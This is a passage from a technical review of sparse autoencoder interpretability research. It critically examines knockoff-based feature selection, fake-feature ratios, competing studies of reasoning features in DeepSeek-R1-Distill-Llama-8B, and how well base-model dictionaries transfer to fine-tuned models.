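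Enkhbayar took the third approach in the sentiment study described earlier, using a statistical method called Model-X knockoffs. The idea is to give every feature a fake twin that behaves like it but has no connection to the label, and then check whether the real feature predicts the label better than its twin. Enkhbayar's procedure had five steps:

1. From the dictionary's 32,768 features, take the 512 with the highest average activation on 4,096 film-review sentences.
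2. Generate a knockoff for each feature without looking at the labels. Swapping any feature with its knockoff should leave the joint distribution of all 1,024 variables unchanged.
3. Fit a single classifier that predicts positive or negative sentiment from the features and knockoffs together. An L1 penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful variables towards zero.
4. Give feature $j$ the score $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$, where $\beta_j$ is its weight in the classifier and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ is its knockoff's.
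5. Find the smallest cutoff $t$ that satisfies the inequality below, and select every feature with a score of at least $t$.

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

The last step works because a feature with no connection to the label is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are due to luck. If 60 features score 0.2 or more and five score −0.2 or less, the estimated share of false discoveries is $(5+1)/60$, or 10%.

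With $q = 0.1$, the cutoff was 0.158. For 129 features to pass, at most 11 can have scored −0.158 or lower.

The guarantee requires knockoffs drawn from the features' true distribution. Enkhbayar used a Gaussian approximation with an estimated covariance matrix, which fits sparse features poorly. For example, one selected feature was exactly zero on 95% of inputs, while a Gaussian knockoff is almost never exactly zero, so swapping the two would change the distribution. Enkhbayar acknowledges the approximation but also writes that the guarantee holds regardless of the underlying distribution, which isn't true of this construction. The 10% is therefore approximate, and Enkhbayar doesn't test how far off it might be.

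Even with perfect knockoffs, the guarantee covers only the average over many repetitions, so it doesn't support Enkhbayar's claim that at most 10% of these particular 129 features are false. The method tests whether a feature adds information about the label beyond what the other features provide, so two features that always fire together can both be rejected even though each tracks sentiment. It also depends on unconnected features scoring below zero about as often as above it, so negative scores can arise by chance, although Enkhbayar describes the features with the most negative scores as misleading.

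Knockoffs protect only against features that pass by chance. In a search for reasoning features, a feature that detects the word "wait" could pass no matter how much data is used. Guo and colleagues add that controlling selection errors doesn't test what happens when someone intervenes on a feature.

### Features that fire on random tokens

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, attribute both unstable and false features partly to the training text. They argue that an autoencoder trained on text unlike the language model's own training data might learn patterns that have little to do with the model. They therefore train the autoencoder on text that the model generates from only the beginning-of-text token.

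To measure the problem, they ran random sequences of tokens through each model. They call a feature "fake" if it is active on more than 10% of these sequences, and the Fake Feature Ratio is the percentage of fake features in a dictionary. The table gives the average ratio over dictionaries trained from two seeds, for three kinds of training text. The Pile and FineWeb are large public text collections, and FineWeb is made up of web pages.

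| Model | Model's own text | The Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.114% | 0.118% | 0.159% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.387% | 0.387% | 0.380% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.466% | 0.446% | 0.436% |
| Gemma 2B | 0.543% | 0.567% | 0.600% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.031% | 0.045% | 0.060% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.190% | 0.293% | 0.271% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.415% | 0.534% | 0.549% |

The model's own text gave the lowest ratio for five of the seven models. The exceptions were the two Pythia models, and Cho and colleagues attribute this to Pythia's training on the Pile. But all the ratios are below 1%, and some of the differences amount to very few features. The GPT-2 dictionaries have 12,288 features, so 0.114% and 0.118% are both about 14 features. The gap is larger for Llama-3.1-8B, with about 68 features out of 16,384 for the model's own text and 88 for the Pile, but two seeds are too few to show how much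 these counts vary by chance.

Training on the model's own text did not consistently increase the overlap between dictionaries trained with different seeds. For Pythia-2.8B, dictionaries trained on the model's own text shared 29% of their features, compared with 13% for those trained on FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers. But the model's own text usually gave slightly less overlap than the Pile or FineWeb. For Llama-3.1-8B, it gave both the lowest Fake Feature Ratio and the lowest overlap, 9%, so the training text that does best on one measure can do worst on the other.

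A feature that fires on random tokens can still be genuine, because random tokens have properties that a model might represent, such as their positions and first letters. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied features of Gemma-2-2B that are active on more than 10% of tokens in ordinary text. Some tracked the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Others promoted words beginning with a particular letter, and a few affected how uncertain the model was about the next token. A feature that tracks distance from the start of the text should also be active on random tokens.

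Sun and colleagues also tested whether such features are accidents of training. They trained a new autoencoder on activations with these features' directions removed, and hardly any frequently active features appeared. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of rarer features, the frequently active ones appeared again. So these features reflect something in the model's activations, although this doesn't confirm the role suggested for each one. Cho and colleagues didn't examine what their fake features responded to, and nobody has checked how many of them are of this kind.

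The ratio can also fail to detect misnamed features. If the random tokens are drawn uniformly from Llama's vocabulary of 128,000, a feature that responds only to ten spellings of "wait" will be active on fewer than one in 10,000 of them, so it would easily pass as genuine even if it were labelled "reflection".

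## Testing whether a feature tracks reasoning or only its wording

A test with random tokens can't show that a feature is misnamed. To test a name such as "reflection", researchers need texts in which the behaviour appears without its usual wording, or the reverse. Two groups studied reasoning features in the same dictionary, trained on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and came to nearly opposite conclusions. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, identified 46 features that they believe are responsible for the model's reasoning. Ma and colleagues tested candidates from this dictionary and several others, and found none that met their three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

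### ReasonScore and its ten words

Galichin and colleagues trained the dictionary on layer 19, using a billion tokens. Half came from ordinary chat conversations and half from reasoning traces, the text that DeepSeek's R1 writes before it answers. The dictionary has 65,536 features, of which 86 are active on an average token, and its explained variance is 0.685.

To find reasoning features, they started from words. They compared how often each word occurs in R1's traces and in formal solutions to the same problems. From the words that R1 uses much more often, they chose ten: "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another". Around each occurrence they marked a window from two tokens before the word to three tokens after it. The score of feature $i$ is

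$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = s_i\,H_i^{0.7} - t_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the feature's share of all feature activation inside the windows, and $t_i$ is its share everywhere else. $H_i$ is the entropy of the feature's activation over the ten words, divided by $\ln 10$ so that it runs from 0 to 1. Heap and colleagues used the same entropy to measure spread.

A feature active only near "wait" has an $H$ of 0, so its score can't be positive. If a feature is equally active near two of the ten words, $H$ is 0.30 and the feature keeps 43% of its share. If it is equally active near all ten, it keeps its full share. The score therefore excludes features that detect only one word, but it favours a feature that detects every word on the list.

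Galichin and colleagues read passages that activated the 200 highest-scoring features and judged that 46 of these features marked uncertainty, exploration or reflection. But the passages came from a collection of reasoning traces, where "wait" nearly always accompanies some kind of reconsideration and sentences about waiting for a bus are rare. Reading them therefore can't distinguish a feature for reconsidering from a feature for words like "wait".

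### What amplifying the features changed

Galichin and colleagues get their causal evidence from steering. While the model was writing, they added each feature's direction at twice the largest activation they had seen on reasoning traces. In one example, they asked the model how many r's are in "strawberry". Without steering, it spelled the word once and answered three. With steering, it spelled the word repeatedly, switched between two and three, and wrote that it was getting confused before finally answering three.

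They first tried all 46 features on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Nine features raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 left it roughly unchanged or lowered it by up to 2 points, and eight lowered it by up to 4 points. They then tested the best nine, and one feature that shortened the traces, on AIME 2024, which has 30 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond, which has 198 multiple-choice science questions. Without steering, the model scored 53.3% on AIME with traces averaging about 12,400 tokens, 93.2% on MATH-500 with about 3,900, and 50.0% on GPQA with about 7,900. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, and the change in trace length for the seven features they report.

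| Feature | AIME accuracy | MATH-500 accuracy | GPQA accuracy | AIME length | MATH-500 length | GPQA length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3942 | +3.4 | −0.2 | −3.5 | −10% | −13% | −15% |
| 4395 | +3.4 | +2.2 | +2.0 | +19% | +5% | +8% |
| 16441 | +6.7 | +1.8 | +4.0 | +13% | +5% | +5% |
| 16778 | +3.4 | +0.8 | +1.0 | +14% | +21% | +14% |
| 25953 | +6.7 | +1.0 | +3.0 | +3% | +8% | +3% |
| 46691 | +3.4 | +1.0 | +4.0 | +13% | +8% | +1% |
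| 61104 | +13.4 | +1.8 | +3.0 | −3% | −8% | −5% |

In the abstract of the version published in 2026, Galichin and colleagues report a 2.2% gain in performance together with traces 20.5% longer, but the two figures come from different features. On MATH-500, steering feature 4395 raised the score by 2.2 points and lengthened traces by about 5%, while steering feature 16778 raised it by 0.8 points and lengthened traces by 20.5%. The largest gain in the table, 13.4 points on AIME for feature 61104, came with slightly shorter traces. Steering therefore changes how long the model reasons, but longer reasoning doesn't account for all the gains.

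The gains are uncertain. On AIME, a 13.4-point gain is four problems, and the standard error of a score near 50% on 30 problems is about 9 points. Every row also uses the same unsteered scores as its baseline, so if the unsteered model scored a little low by chance, every feature would look helpful. The MATH-500 gains are also less reliable because Galichin and colleagues chose the nine features by their scores on those same problems. They compare steering only with no steering, so we can't tell from the table whether a random direction of the same length would have done as well.

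The steering table lists majority-vote scores over four answers, and another table in the paper lists single-answer accuracy, but the unsteered scores in the two tables are identical on all three benchmarks. If those are single-answer scores, part of the apparent gain from steering comes from voting.

### Do the words themselves matter?

Galichin and colleagues tested whether their ten reasoning words affect the model's accuracy. When they prevented the model from writing any of these words during its reasoning, accuracy on AIME fell from 53.3% to 20.0%. Banning ten random words instead lowered it to 48.6% on average over ten different sets. On GPQA, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 41.9% with the reasoning words banned and to 48.5% with random words banned. The gap was smaller on MATH-500, where accuracy fell from 93.2% to 86.6% and 89.4%, respectively.

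This is good evidence that the model needs some of these words, and it supports the view that wording can be part of how a model reasons. It doesn't show that any feature tracks a change of course, because the experiment didn't involve features.

A word that looks like a correction also doesn't always lead to one. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) describes an experiment on OLMo-3 RL-Zero, an open model trained to reason by reinforcement learning. The researchers inserted either "Wait," or the neutral "Next," after a correct step. The model changed its values no more often after "Wait," than after "Next," (the difference was −1.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.5 to 2.0), but judges labelled the text after "Wait," as a revision 15.3 points more often.

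These cases contained no mistake to fix, so the result leaves open whether "Wait," helps after a wrong step. It does show that text can look more reflective while the calculation stays the same. This is a problem for labels based on how steered text reads, and Galichin and colleagues had GPT-4o describe their 46 features this way.

### A theorem about cues and sparsity

Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect dictionaries to pick up wording instead of reasoning. They model an activation on reasoning text as

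$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The direction $v_1$ represents a cue that is the same in every trace, such as the presence of "wait", and $a$ is the cue's strength. The vector $g$ represents everything that varies between traces, including the phrasing and how the problem is divided into steps. It is random, with an expected squared length of 1 spread equally over $n$ directions that are perpendicular to each other and to $v_1$.

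They then assume the best case, a dictionary that already contains all these directions, and ask which features remain active under an L1 penalty of $\lambda$. If the directions are perpendicular, the penalty pulls every coordinate towards zero by $\lambda/2$, and any coordinate smaller than that in magnitude becomes zero.

Take $a = 1$, $b = 1$, $n = 100$ and $\lambda = 0.4$. The cue keeps an activation of $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. Each of the other 100 coordinates has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so about 95% of them fall below the threshold of 0.2 and disappear. The theorem bounds the expected energy (squared length) that survives from $b\,g$:

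$$\text{surviving energy} \le b^2\,\frac{2\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

Here $\phi$ is the standard normal density. In the example, $u = 2$ and the bound is 0.054, so at most 5.4% of the varying part remains. The exact formula in the proof gives about 1.2%, but the cue keeps 64% of its energy.

Ma and colleagues also prove a much weaker version of the bound for TopK. With the same 100 directions and five active features, it allows up to 63% of the varying energy to survive. With eight or more active features, the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer sets a limit.

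The theorem's weakness is its assumption that $g$, the varying part, is isotropic. This means it varies equally in all directions, so it contains no stable reasoning direction for a dictionary to find. If we add one with a strength of 0.5 in every trace, the same arithmetic leaves it with an activation of 0.3, and the dictionary has a reasoning feature as well as a cue feature. The mathematics also doesn't require $v_1$ to be a word. If models expressed reflection in many wordings but represented it along one direction, sparsity would favour the reflection feature and suppress the wordings.

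The theorem shows that sparsity favours whatever is stable and concentrated, but it can't establish whether that is the wording or the reasoning. Ma and colleagues call the theory's value motivational and base their conclusion on experiments.

### Selecting candidates and injecting tokens

Their experiments begin with contrastive selection. For reasoning text they used s1K-1.1, a set of 1,000 mathematics problems with written-out reasoning, and General Inquiry, about 6,000 questions on many subjects. For other text they used part of the Pile. In each passage they took a feature's highest activation on any token, and then compared the two kinds of text by Cohen's $d$:

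$$d = \frac{\text{mean on reasoning text} - \text{mean on other text}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

If a feature averages 3 on reasoning text and 1 on other text, with a standard deviation of 2, then $d = 1$. Ma and colleagues kept the 100 features with the highest $d$ for each combination of model, layer and reasoning corpus, which they call a configuration.

The two kinds of text differ in much more than reasoning. The reasoning text is mostly written in the first person and works towards an answer, while the other text is a mixture of books, web pages and articles. The top features also depended heavily on which reasoning corpus was used. On the two Gemma-3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 were the same for both reasoning corpora.

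The passages were also short, at most 64 tokens, while the distilled model's traces in the steering experiments run to thousands. If Ma and colleagues kept the beginning of each trace, their sample consists largely of openings, in which a model restates the problem and outlines its approach. Corrections usually come later, so a backtracking feature would have had little chance of being selected.

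The next step was token injection, a test of whether a few words alone can activate a candidate:

1. Find the tokens, pairs and triples of tokens on which the feature is most active in the reasoning corpus.
2. Insert some of them into 500 non-reasoning passages. There were eight ways of doing so, such as placing three tokens at the start, scattering them, or inserting two pairs.
3. Compare the feature's activations with those on 500 passages without insertions, again using Cohen's $d$.
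4. Classify the feature by the strongest effect among the eight.

The shares in the table combine all 14 main configurations, or 1,400 results.

| Class | Effect of injection | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | $d$ of at least 0.8 | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | $d$ from 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | $d$ from 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Context-dependent | $d$ below 0.2, or not significant | 26% |

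Ma and colleagues summarise this as 45–90% of features activating after injection. Their abstract gives this range alongside the full count of 22 configurations, but it covers only the 14 main ones. Including the other eight widens it to 43–96%. The low end comes from two Gemma-2 models, where injection had a large effect on no more than 8% of candidates. The high end comes from two repeats on Gemma-3-4B that ranked features by other measures.

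The label "activating" also overstates the effect in the weakest class, where $d$ can be as low as 0.2. If activations were normally distributed, a $d$ of 0.2 would mean that a passage with injected tokens activates the feature more strongly than one without them 56% of the time, compared with 50% for no effect. At a $d$ of 0.8, it would do so 71% of the time. Counting only effects of at least 0.5 lowers the share of features classed as activating from 45–90% to 29–75% across the main configurations. That is still a large share, and chance doesn't explain it, because with 500 passages on each side, even the best of eight attempts would rarely reach 0.2 if the tokens had no effect.

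It is unclear whether the particular tokens matter, because Ma and colleagues report no control with random tokens. Part of the effect could come from breaking up a passage with words that don't belong there. In the one configuration where they tried to compare activation levels, on Gemma-3-12B, injection raised the mean from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text. They describe this as parity, but the median rose only from 26 to 69, less than half of the 144 on reasoning text.

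### Counterexamples written by a language model

Features that did not respond to injected tokens went on to a harder test. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of them from each configuration and had Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, try to prove each one spurious. Gemini received the feature's top tokens and several passages that activated it, and proposed a hypothesis about what it detects. Then, in each round, it wrote ten new texts:

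- Five contained no reasoning but fitted the hypothesis. One of these counted as a false positive if the feature's activation exceeded half its maximum on the reasoning corpus.
- Five paraphrased reasoning passages that had strongly activated the feature. One of these counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum.

The search ended after three successes of each kind, or after ten rounds. Gemini then used the results to classify the feature as genuine or as a confound, meaning something that merely accompanies reasoning.

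None of the 248 features from the main configurations or the 117 from three other models qualified as genuine. The thresholds were fair, since a feature could still qualify if it activated slightly on the wrong text or if its activation dropped moderately after a paraphrase.

Ma and colleagues publish the counterexamples for 20 features of Gemma-3-4B, and some are very convincing. One feature was active on the "I" in "First, I need to", and was just as active in a passage where the narrator needed to catch their breath after running from the subway. Another was active on assorted words from school problems, such as "eggs" and "sharing", when they appeared in a description of a garden.

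Several of the supposedly non-reasoning texts describe someone working out a practical problem. In one, the narrator checks whether the car tires are properly inflated by looking up the recommended pressure and figuring out which tire looks low. In another, the narrator works out which board of a bookshelf goes at the bottom. A feature for planning should be active on these texts. They count as false positives only if reasoning means solving a mathematical or intellectual problem.

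Some paraphrases have the opposite fault of leaving out the reasoning. In two passages, one about making software multilingual and one about the ethics of AI, a writer plans an answer. The paraphrases state conclusions about the subject but omit the planning, so a feature that detects planning should not activate on them. The better paraphrases keep every step, such as one that starts with seven marbles, adds two and arrives at nine. A feature that doesn't activate on that paraphrase doesn't track arithmetic reasoning, although it could still track a narrator announcing what they will do next.

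### Results for the distilled model

For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Ma and colleagues used the dictionary that Galichin and colleagues had trained on layer 19.

| Measure | s1K-1.1 | General Inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Mean $d$ of the 100 candidates | 0.675 | 0.781 |
| Token-driven | 46 | 25 |
| Partially token-driven | 12 | 14 |
| Weakly token-driven | 19 | 20 |
| Context-dependent | 23 | 41 |
| Mean effect of the best injection | 0.899 | 0.521 |
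| Features tested with counterexamples | 20 | 20 |
| Classified as genuine | 0 | 0 |
| Rejected with high confidence | 14 | 19 |

On mathematics, 77 of the 100 candidates responded to injected tokens, 58 of them with at least a medium effect. On general questions, the numbers were 59 and 39. So this model is not an exception, even though both it and its dictionary were trained on reasoning traces. But Gemini was least confident in its rejections for this model on mathematics, where it made only 14 of 20 with high confidence, compared with at least 90% in every other main configuration.

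These rows don't directly refute Galichin and colleagues, because Ma and colleagues selected their own candidates by Cohen's $d$ and don't report how many of the 46 features were among them or how those features fared. A feature that is active throughout R1's style of writing would have a high Cohen's $d$ but a lower ReasonScore, because it is also active away from the ten words. Running the same tests on the 46 features would settle much of the disagreement and would need no new training, since both groups used the same dictionary.

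### Could a genuine feature have passed?

A test that rejects everything might be right every time, or it might be unable to accept anything. Researchers usually check this with a positive control, a case known to be genuine that should pass. Ma and colleagues report no positive control in the paper or its appendices.

This limits what we can learn from the number 248. Suppose a fraction $\pi$ of the features are genuine and the test recognises a genuine one with probability $s$. If features are independent, the chance of finding none among 248 is

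$$(1 - \pi s)^{248}$$

With a perfect test, this drops below 5% once $\pi$ exceeds 1.2%, so genuine features would have to be very rare. If the test recognises only one genuine feature in ten, as many as 12% could be genuine. If it can't recognise any, the result puts no limit on how many could be genuine.

Ten rounds of attempts could make even a good feature likely to fail. Gemini could try 50 candidate texts for false positives and 50 for false negatives, and the search ends once it has three of each. If each text had a 10% chance of fooling the feature, Gemini would have about a 79% chance of reaching that threshold within ten rounds.

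In practice, though, the searches ended much sooner. Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 features, which they describe as all the features from the main experiments, although those experiments had 248. Three quarters of the searches finished within two rounds, and only three reached the limit of ten. If a feature were fooled 10% of the time, its search would finish within two rounds less than 1% of the time. So most of these features failed often on the texts that Gemini wrote, and the generous limit had little effect on the result. A more serious weakness is that Gemini also decided which of its texts contained reasoning, as the examples about tires and bookshelves show.

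A separate problem is that token injection removes features before they are tested against counterexamples. It eliminated nearly three quarters of the candidates, including the 18% with weak effects. Yet some genuine features should respond to injected tokens. Inserting three French words into an English passage should activate a genuine feature for French. Likewise, "wait" in the middle of a passage may lead a model to prepare for a correction, which could activate a feature for upcoming corrections. Injection shows that certain words are sufficient to activate a feature, which is a reason to distrust a name like "reflection", but only counterexamples can show that the name is wrong.

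A feature that detects French text would make a simple positive control for the counterexample search. It should stay active when French text is paraphrased in French, and inactive on English text about Paris. If Gemini rejected this feature, the test would be too strict. If the feature passed, that would show the procedure can accept some features, but not that it could recognise one for something as varied as reasoning.

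### "Minimal changes" under steering

Ma and colleagues also steered the three top-ranked features on layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B at twice the maximum activation, the same strength Galichin and colleagues used. They report in their abstract that this yielded "minimal changes".

| Feature | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

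The word "minimal" is accurate for feature 578 but not for the other two features. Feature 1053 lowered accuracy on GPQA by 24 points, from 75 correct answers to 27. The phrase in the body of the paper, "minimal changes or degradations", is more accurate.

The size of the drop doesn't show that these features track reasoning. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%. A model that scores 13.6% is probably failing to produce usable answers, and a large enough push in almost any direction could cause that. The experiment can't separate damage to reasoning from general damage to the model without a random direction for comparison or a weaker push.

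The two steering studies are hard to compare because Galichin and colleagues report features they had already screened for their effect on accuracy, while Ma and colleagues took the features that best separated two kinds of text. The text that activates a feature is a poor guide to what the feature does when amplified. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) selects features by their effects. The method first keeps those that make the keywords of a reasoning strategy more likely as the next word, which removes over 99% of the dictionary, and then ranks the remaining features by how well they control the strategy. The paper reports that redirecting models that had started on a wrong path raised accuracy by 7 percentage points.

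If that gain holds up, such features are useful for control. But the gain wouldn't show that they represent the strategy, since they were chosen for promoting its keywords. Ma and colleagues point out that simple changes to the wording and length of a model's output can also raise benchmark scores, so they don't treat steering performance as reliable evidence for or against a reasoning feature.

### Reasoning spread over many features or many tokens

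Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features picked by contrastive selection in the settings they tested. They don't rule out that some features respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, that a model spreads information about reasoning over many features, or that it represents this information in a nonlinear way that no single direction captures.

Reasoning may also be spread over many tokens. A correction takes at least a sentence, but an ordinary dictionary decomposes the activation at one token at a time. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) compares such dictionaries with ones that work on whole chunks of text. The researchers looked for features that detect five relations, including planning, induction and backtracking. In the first test, they removed the verbal cues from a passage but kept the relation, and measured how often the feature still detected it. In the second,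 they kept the cues but removed the relation, and measured how often the feature stayed below its cutoff. Both tests are necessary, because a feature that was always active would score perfectly on the first.

The chunk-level feature was active on 66% of backtracking passages without words like "wait", while the features from two token-level dictionaries were active on less than 5%. The token-level result fits what Ma and colleagues found. The chunk-level feature missed about a third of the passages, but it is the closest so far to a reasoning feature that stays active when the wording changes.

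It also bears on the theorem, because if everything except the cue pointed in a different direction in each trace, no single feature could detect backtracking across many passages without cue words. Something in those passages must be stable. It could be backtracking itself or a kind of story that tends to involve a change of plan, and only carefully matched passages could distinguish the two. A direction found in a whole chunk also may not be one the model uses at any particular token, so the feature would still have to pass an intervention test before anyone could say that the model reasons with it.

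## How well base-model dictionaries work on fine-tuned models

The reasoning features in the last section came from a dictionary trained on the distilled model. Most fine-tuned models have no dictionary of their own, so a researcher must either train one or use the base model's. The base model's dictionary is a reasonable choice if it decomposes the fine-tuned model's activations about as well as a new one would.

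### Separating the model from the text

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but people also use the fine-tuned model on different text. In a hypothetical example, a base-model dictionary explains 80% of the variance in the base model's activations on web pages, and 70% in the chat model's activations on conversations. The ten-point drop could come from the new model, the new text or both. To find out, a researcher has to score the same dictionary on both models with both kinds of text.

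| | General text | Fine-tuning text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 80% | 75% |
| Fine-tuned model | 78% | 70% |

Only the model changes within a column, and only the text changes within a row. In this example, changing the model loses two points on general text but five on fine-tuning text, so the size of the loss depends on the text used to measure it.

The four scores also have different denominators, since the variance of the activations differs from cell to cell. It is fairer to compare the bottom right score with that of a second dictionary, trained on the fine-tuned model and scored on the same activations. Both scores then have the same denominator, so any gap between them comes from reconstruction error. The second score is a ceiling if both dictionaries have the same size, sparsity and amount of training. The gap reflects only the difference between the models if the second dictionary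 was trained on general text, like the base dictionary. If it was trained on conversations, the gap also includes the benefit of that training text.

### The first tests, in 2024

In 2024, researchers ran most of this comparison on two small chat models, Mistral-7B Instruct and Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, and their base models. They trained a dictionary on a middle layer of each of the four models, using text from the Pile. They excluded activations with extreme lengths, fewer than 1% of the total, because the transferred dictionaries couldn't reconstruct them. Transfer failed altogether on a third pair, from the first version of Gemma 2B. The table gives results on the Pile, and its last column shows how much next-token loss increases when reconstructions replace the activations.

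| Model | Dictionary | L0 | Explained variance | Loss recovered | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral base | Base | 95 | 68.1% | 98.71% | 0.12 |
| Mistral chat | Base | 126 | 60.9% | 98.85% | 0.10 |
| Mistral chat | Chat | 101 | 69.2% | 99.01% | 0.08 |
| Qwen base | Base | 22 | 74.4% | 96.58% | 0.36 |
| Qwen chat | Base | 18 | 59.2% | 97.64% | 0.24 |
| Qwen chat | Chat | 27 | 76.1% | 95.75% | 0.43 |

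On Mistral's chat model, the base dictionary explained 8.3 points less variance than the chat dictionary despite using more features, but it increased the loss only slightly more. On Qwen's chat model, the base dictionary explained 16.9 points less variance and used fewer features, but the model predicted text better with the base dictionary's reconstructions than with the chat dictionary's.

So most of what the base dictionaries failed to rebuild mattered little for predicting the Pile. This suggests that they can help in studying how a chat model processes ordinary text, but it is weaker evidence that they can show what fine-tuning changed, because the Pile text had no chat formatting. A property that matters only when the model answers a user could be missing from the reconstructions without affecting this loss.

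They therefore also had the chat models answer about 50 instructions and scored the same dictionaries on the answers. For Mistral's chat model, explained variance fell from 60.9% to 49.7% with the base dictionary and from 69.2% to 54.4% with the chat dictionary. For Qwen's, it fell from 59.2% to 57.0% with the base dictionary and from 76.1% to 66.6% with the chat dictionary.

These figures cover three of the four combinations of model and text for each base dictionary. With Mistral, the dictionary lost 7.2 points on the Pile when the model changed, then another 11.2 when the text changed. With Qwen, it lost 15.2 points when the model changed and only 2.2 more when the text did. Two pairs are too few to say which pattern is typical. In both pairs, though, the chat dictionary also lost about 10 to 15 points when the text changed, even on its own model. Training a new dictionary on general text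 would therefore solve only part of the problem.

Loss is hard to interpret on users' instructions. Qwen's chat model predicted the instructions better with the base dictionary's reconstructions than with its original activations, so the loss recovered was 104%. Fine-tuning teaches a chat model to answer instructions, not to predict them, so a lower loss on them doesn't mean the reconstruction is more faithful.

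The researchers also tried the chat dictionaries on the base models. On Mistral's base model, the chat dictionary explained 52.6% of the variance, compared with 68.1% for the base dictionary. This gap is larger than the one in the other direction, which suggests that fine-tuning also changed or weakened existing features. If it had only added new ones, the chat dictionary would still contain the base model's features and should work well on it. Part of the gap may be due to sparsity, since the chat dictionary used fewer features than the base dictionary (72 against 95).

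### Adapting a base dictionary

If the gap is too large, a researcher can continue training the base dictionary on the fine-tuned model's activations. The 2024 team did this with 5 million tokens for Mistral and 2.5 million for Qwen. Training the Mistral chat dictionary from scratch had taken 800 million tokens, so adapting the base dictionary took about 0.6% as many.

| Chat model | Base dictionary | Adapted dictionary | Chat dictionary |
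|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, explained variance | 32.2% | 65.4% | 69.4% |
| Mistral, L0 | 170 | 86 | 101 |
| Qwen, explained variance | −160.2% | 74.2% | 76.2% |
| Qwen, L0 | 46 | 28 | 28 |

Adaptation closed nearly all of the reconstruction gap without using more features than the chat dictionary. The researchers didn't check whether the adapted features were as easy to interpret. Ghosh and colleagues found that reconstruction levels off long before features stabilise, which is a reason for caution. A few million tokens are enough to learn the long vectors and the common differences between two models, but they may contain few examples of a rare feature that fine-tuning introduced.

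Google DeepMind ran a similar test on a larger model with its Gemma Scope dictionaries. To set an upper benchmark, its researchers trained dictionaries on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B, using the same documents as for the base model but formatting each one as a chat message. They then scored both kinds of dictionary on 1,024 responses from the tuned model. The base dictionaries raised the loss almost as little as the ones trained on the tuned model. The gap in explained variance was larger, as it had been for Mistral and Qwen.

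The DeepMind team suggested that fine-tuning mostly reweights existing features and adds some chat-specific ones that have little effect on next-token prediction. A base dictionary that missed the new features would explain less variance but barely change the loss. The team also tested a simpler explanation, that the tuned model's activations are just longer or shorter than the base model's. Rescaling them to the same average length did not improve the base dictionaries' results, so a difference in scale doesn't account for the gap.

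### Feature drift in six models

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, ran the comparison on more models and layers. They tested two sizes each of Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, at three layers in each model, about 35%, 55% and 75% of the way through. Their base dictionaries were TopK dictionaries with 65,536 features, 100 of them active per token, trained on 2 billion tokens of general text. For the ceiling, they trained dictionaries on the chat models, using 0.5 billion tokens of real conversations.

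Galichin and colleagues measured three of the four combinations of model (base or chat) and text (general or conversational). Switching the base model from general text to conversations raised the unexplained fraction of the variance by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model, still on conversations, added another 2–3%. The base dictionaries were about 9% worse than the chat dictionaries on the same activations. Galichin and colleagues don't specify whether these figures are percentage points or relative changes. If the unexplained fraction starts at 0.20, a five-point increase takes it to 0.25, while a 5% relative increase takes it only to 0.21.

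In either case, the text mattered about twice as much as the model. The chat models weren't scored on general text, so the change of model might have mattered more or less there. The 9% gap doesn't measure only the change of model, because the chat dictionaries were also trained on conversations. But they had only a quarter as much training text as the base dictionaries, so the best achievable score may be higher than theirs.

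Results differed between model families, which the averages don't show. The base dictionaries for Qwen2.5 lost very little in any setting. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data. If that is right, how well a dictionary transfers depends on how much of the fine-tuning text the base model had already seen and on how far fine-tuning moved the weights.

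A base dictionary could work on a chat model simply because the two models have nearly the same activations. To check, Galichin and colleagues ran the same general text through both models and compared the activation vectors token by token. For 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer, the cosine similarity was below 0.9. They then calculated two ratios on these tokens alone. The first compares the error of the dictionary with the distance between the two models:

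$$\text{explained ratio} = \frac{\text{average of } \lVert x_{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}_{\text{chat}} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert x_{\text{chat}} - x_{\text{base}} \rVert^2}$$

An explained ratio below 1 means that the dictionary's reconstruction is closer to the chat model's activation than the base model's activation is. This ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The intersection ratio, which is the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in either, ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. If each model has 100 active features, the models share about 18 of them at a ratio of 0.1 and about 67 at 0.5.

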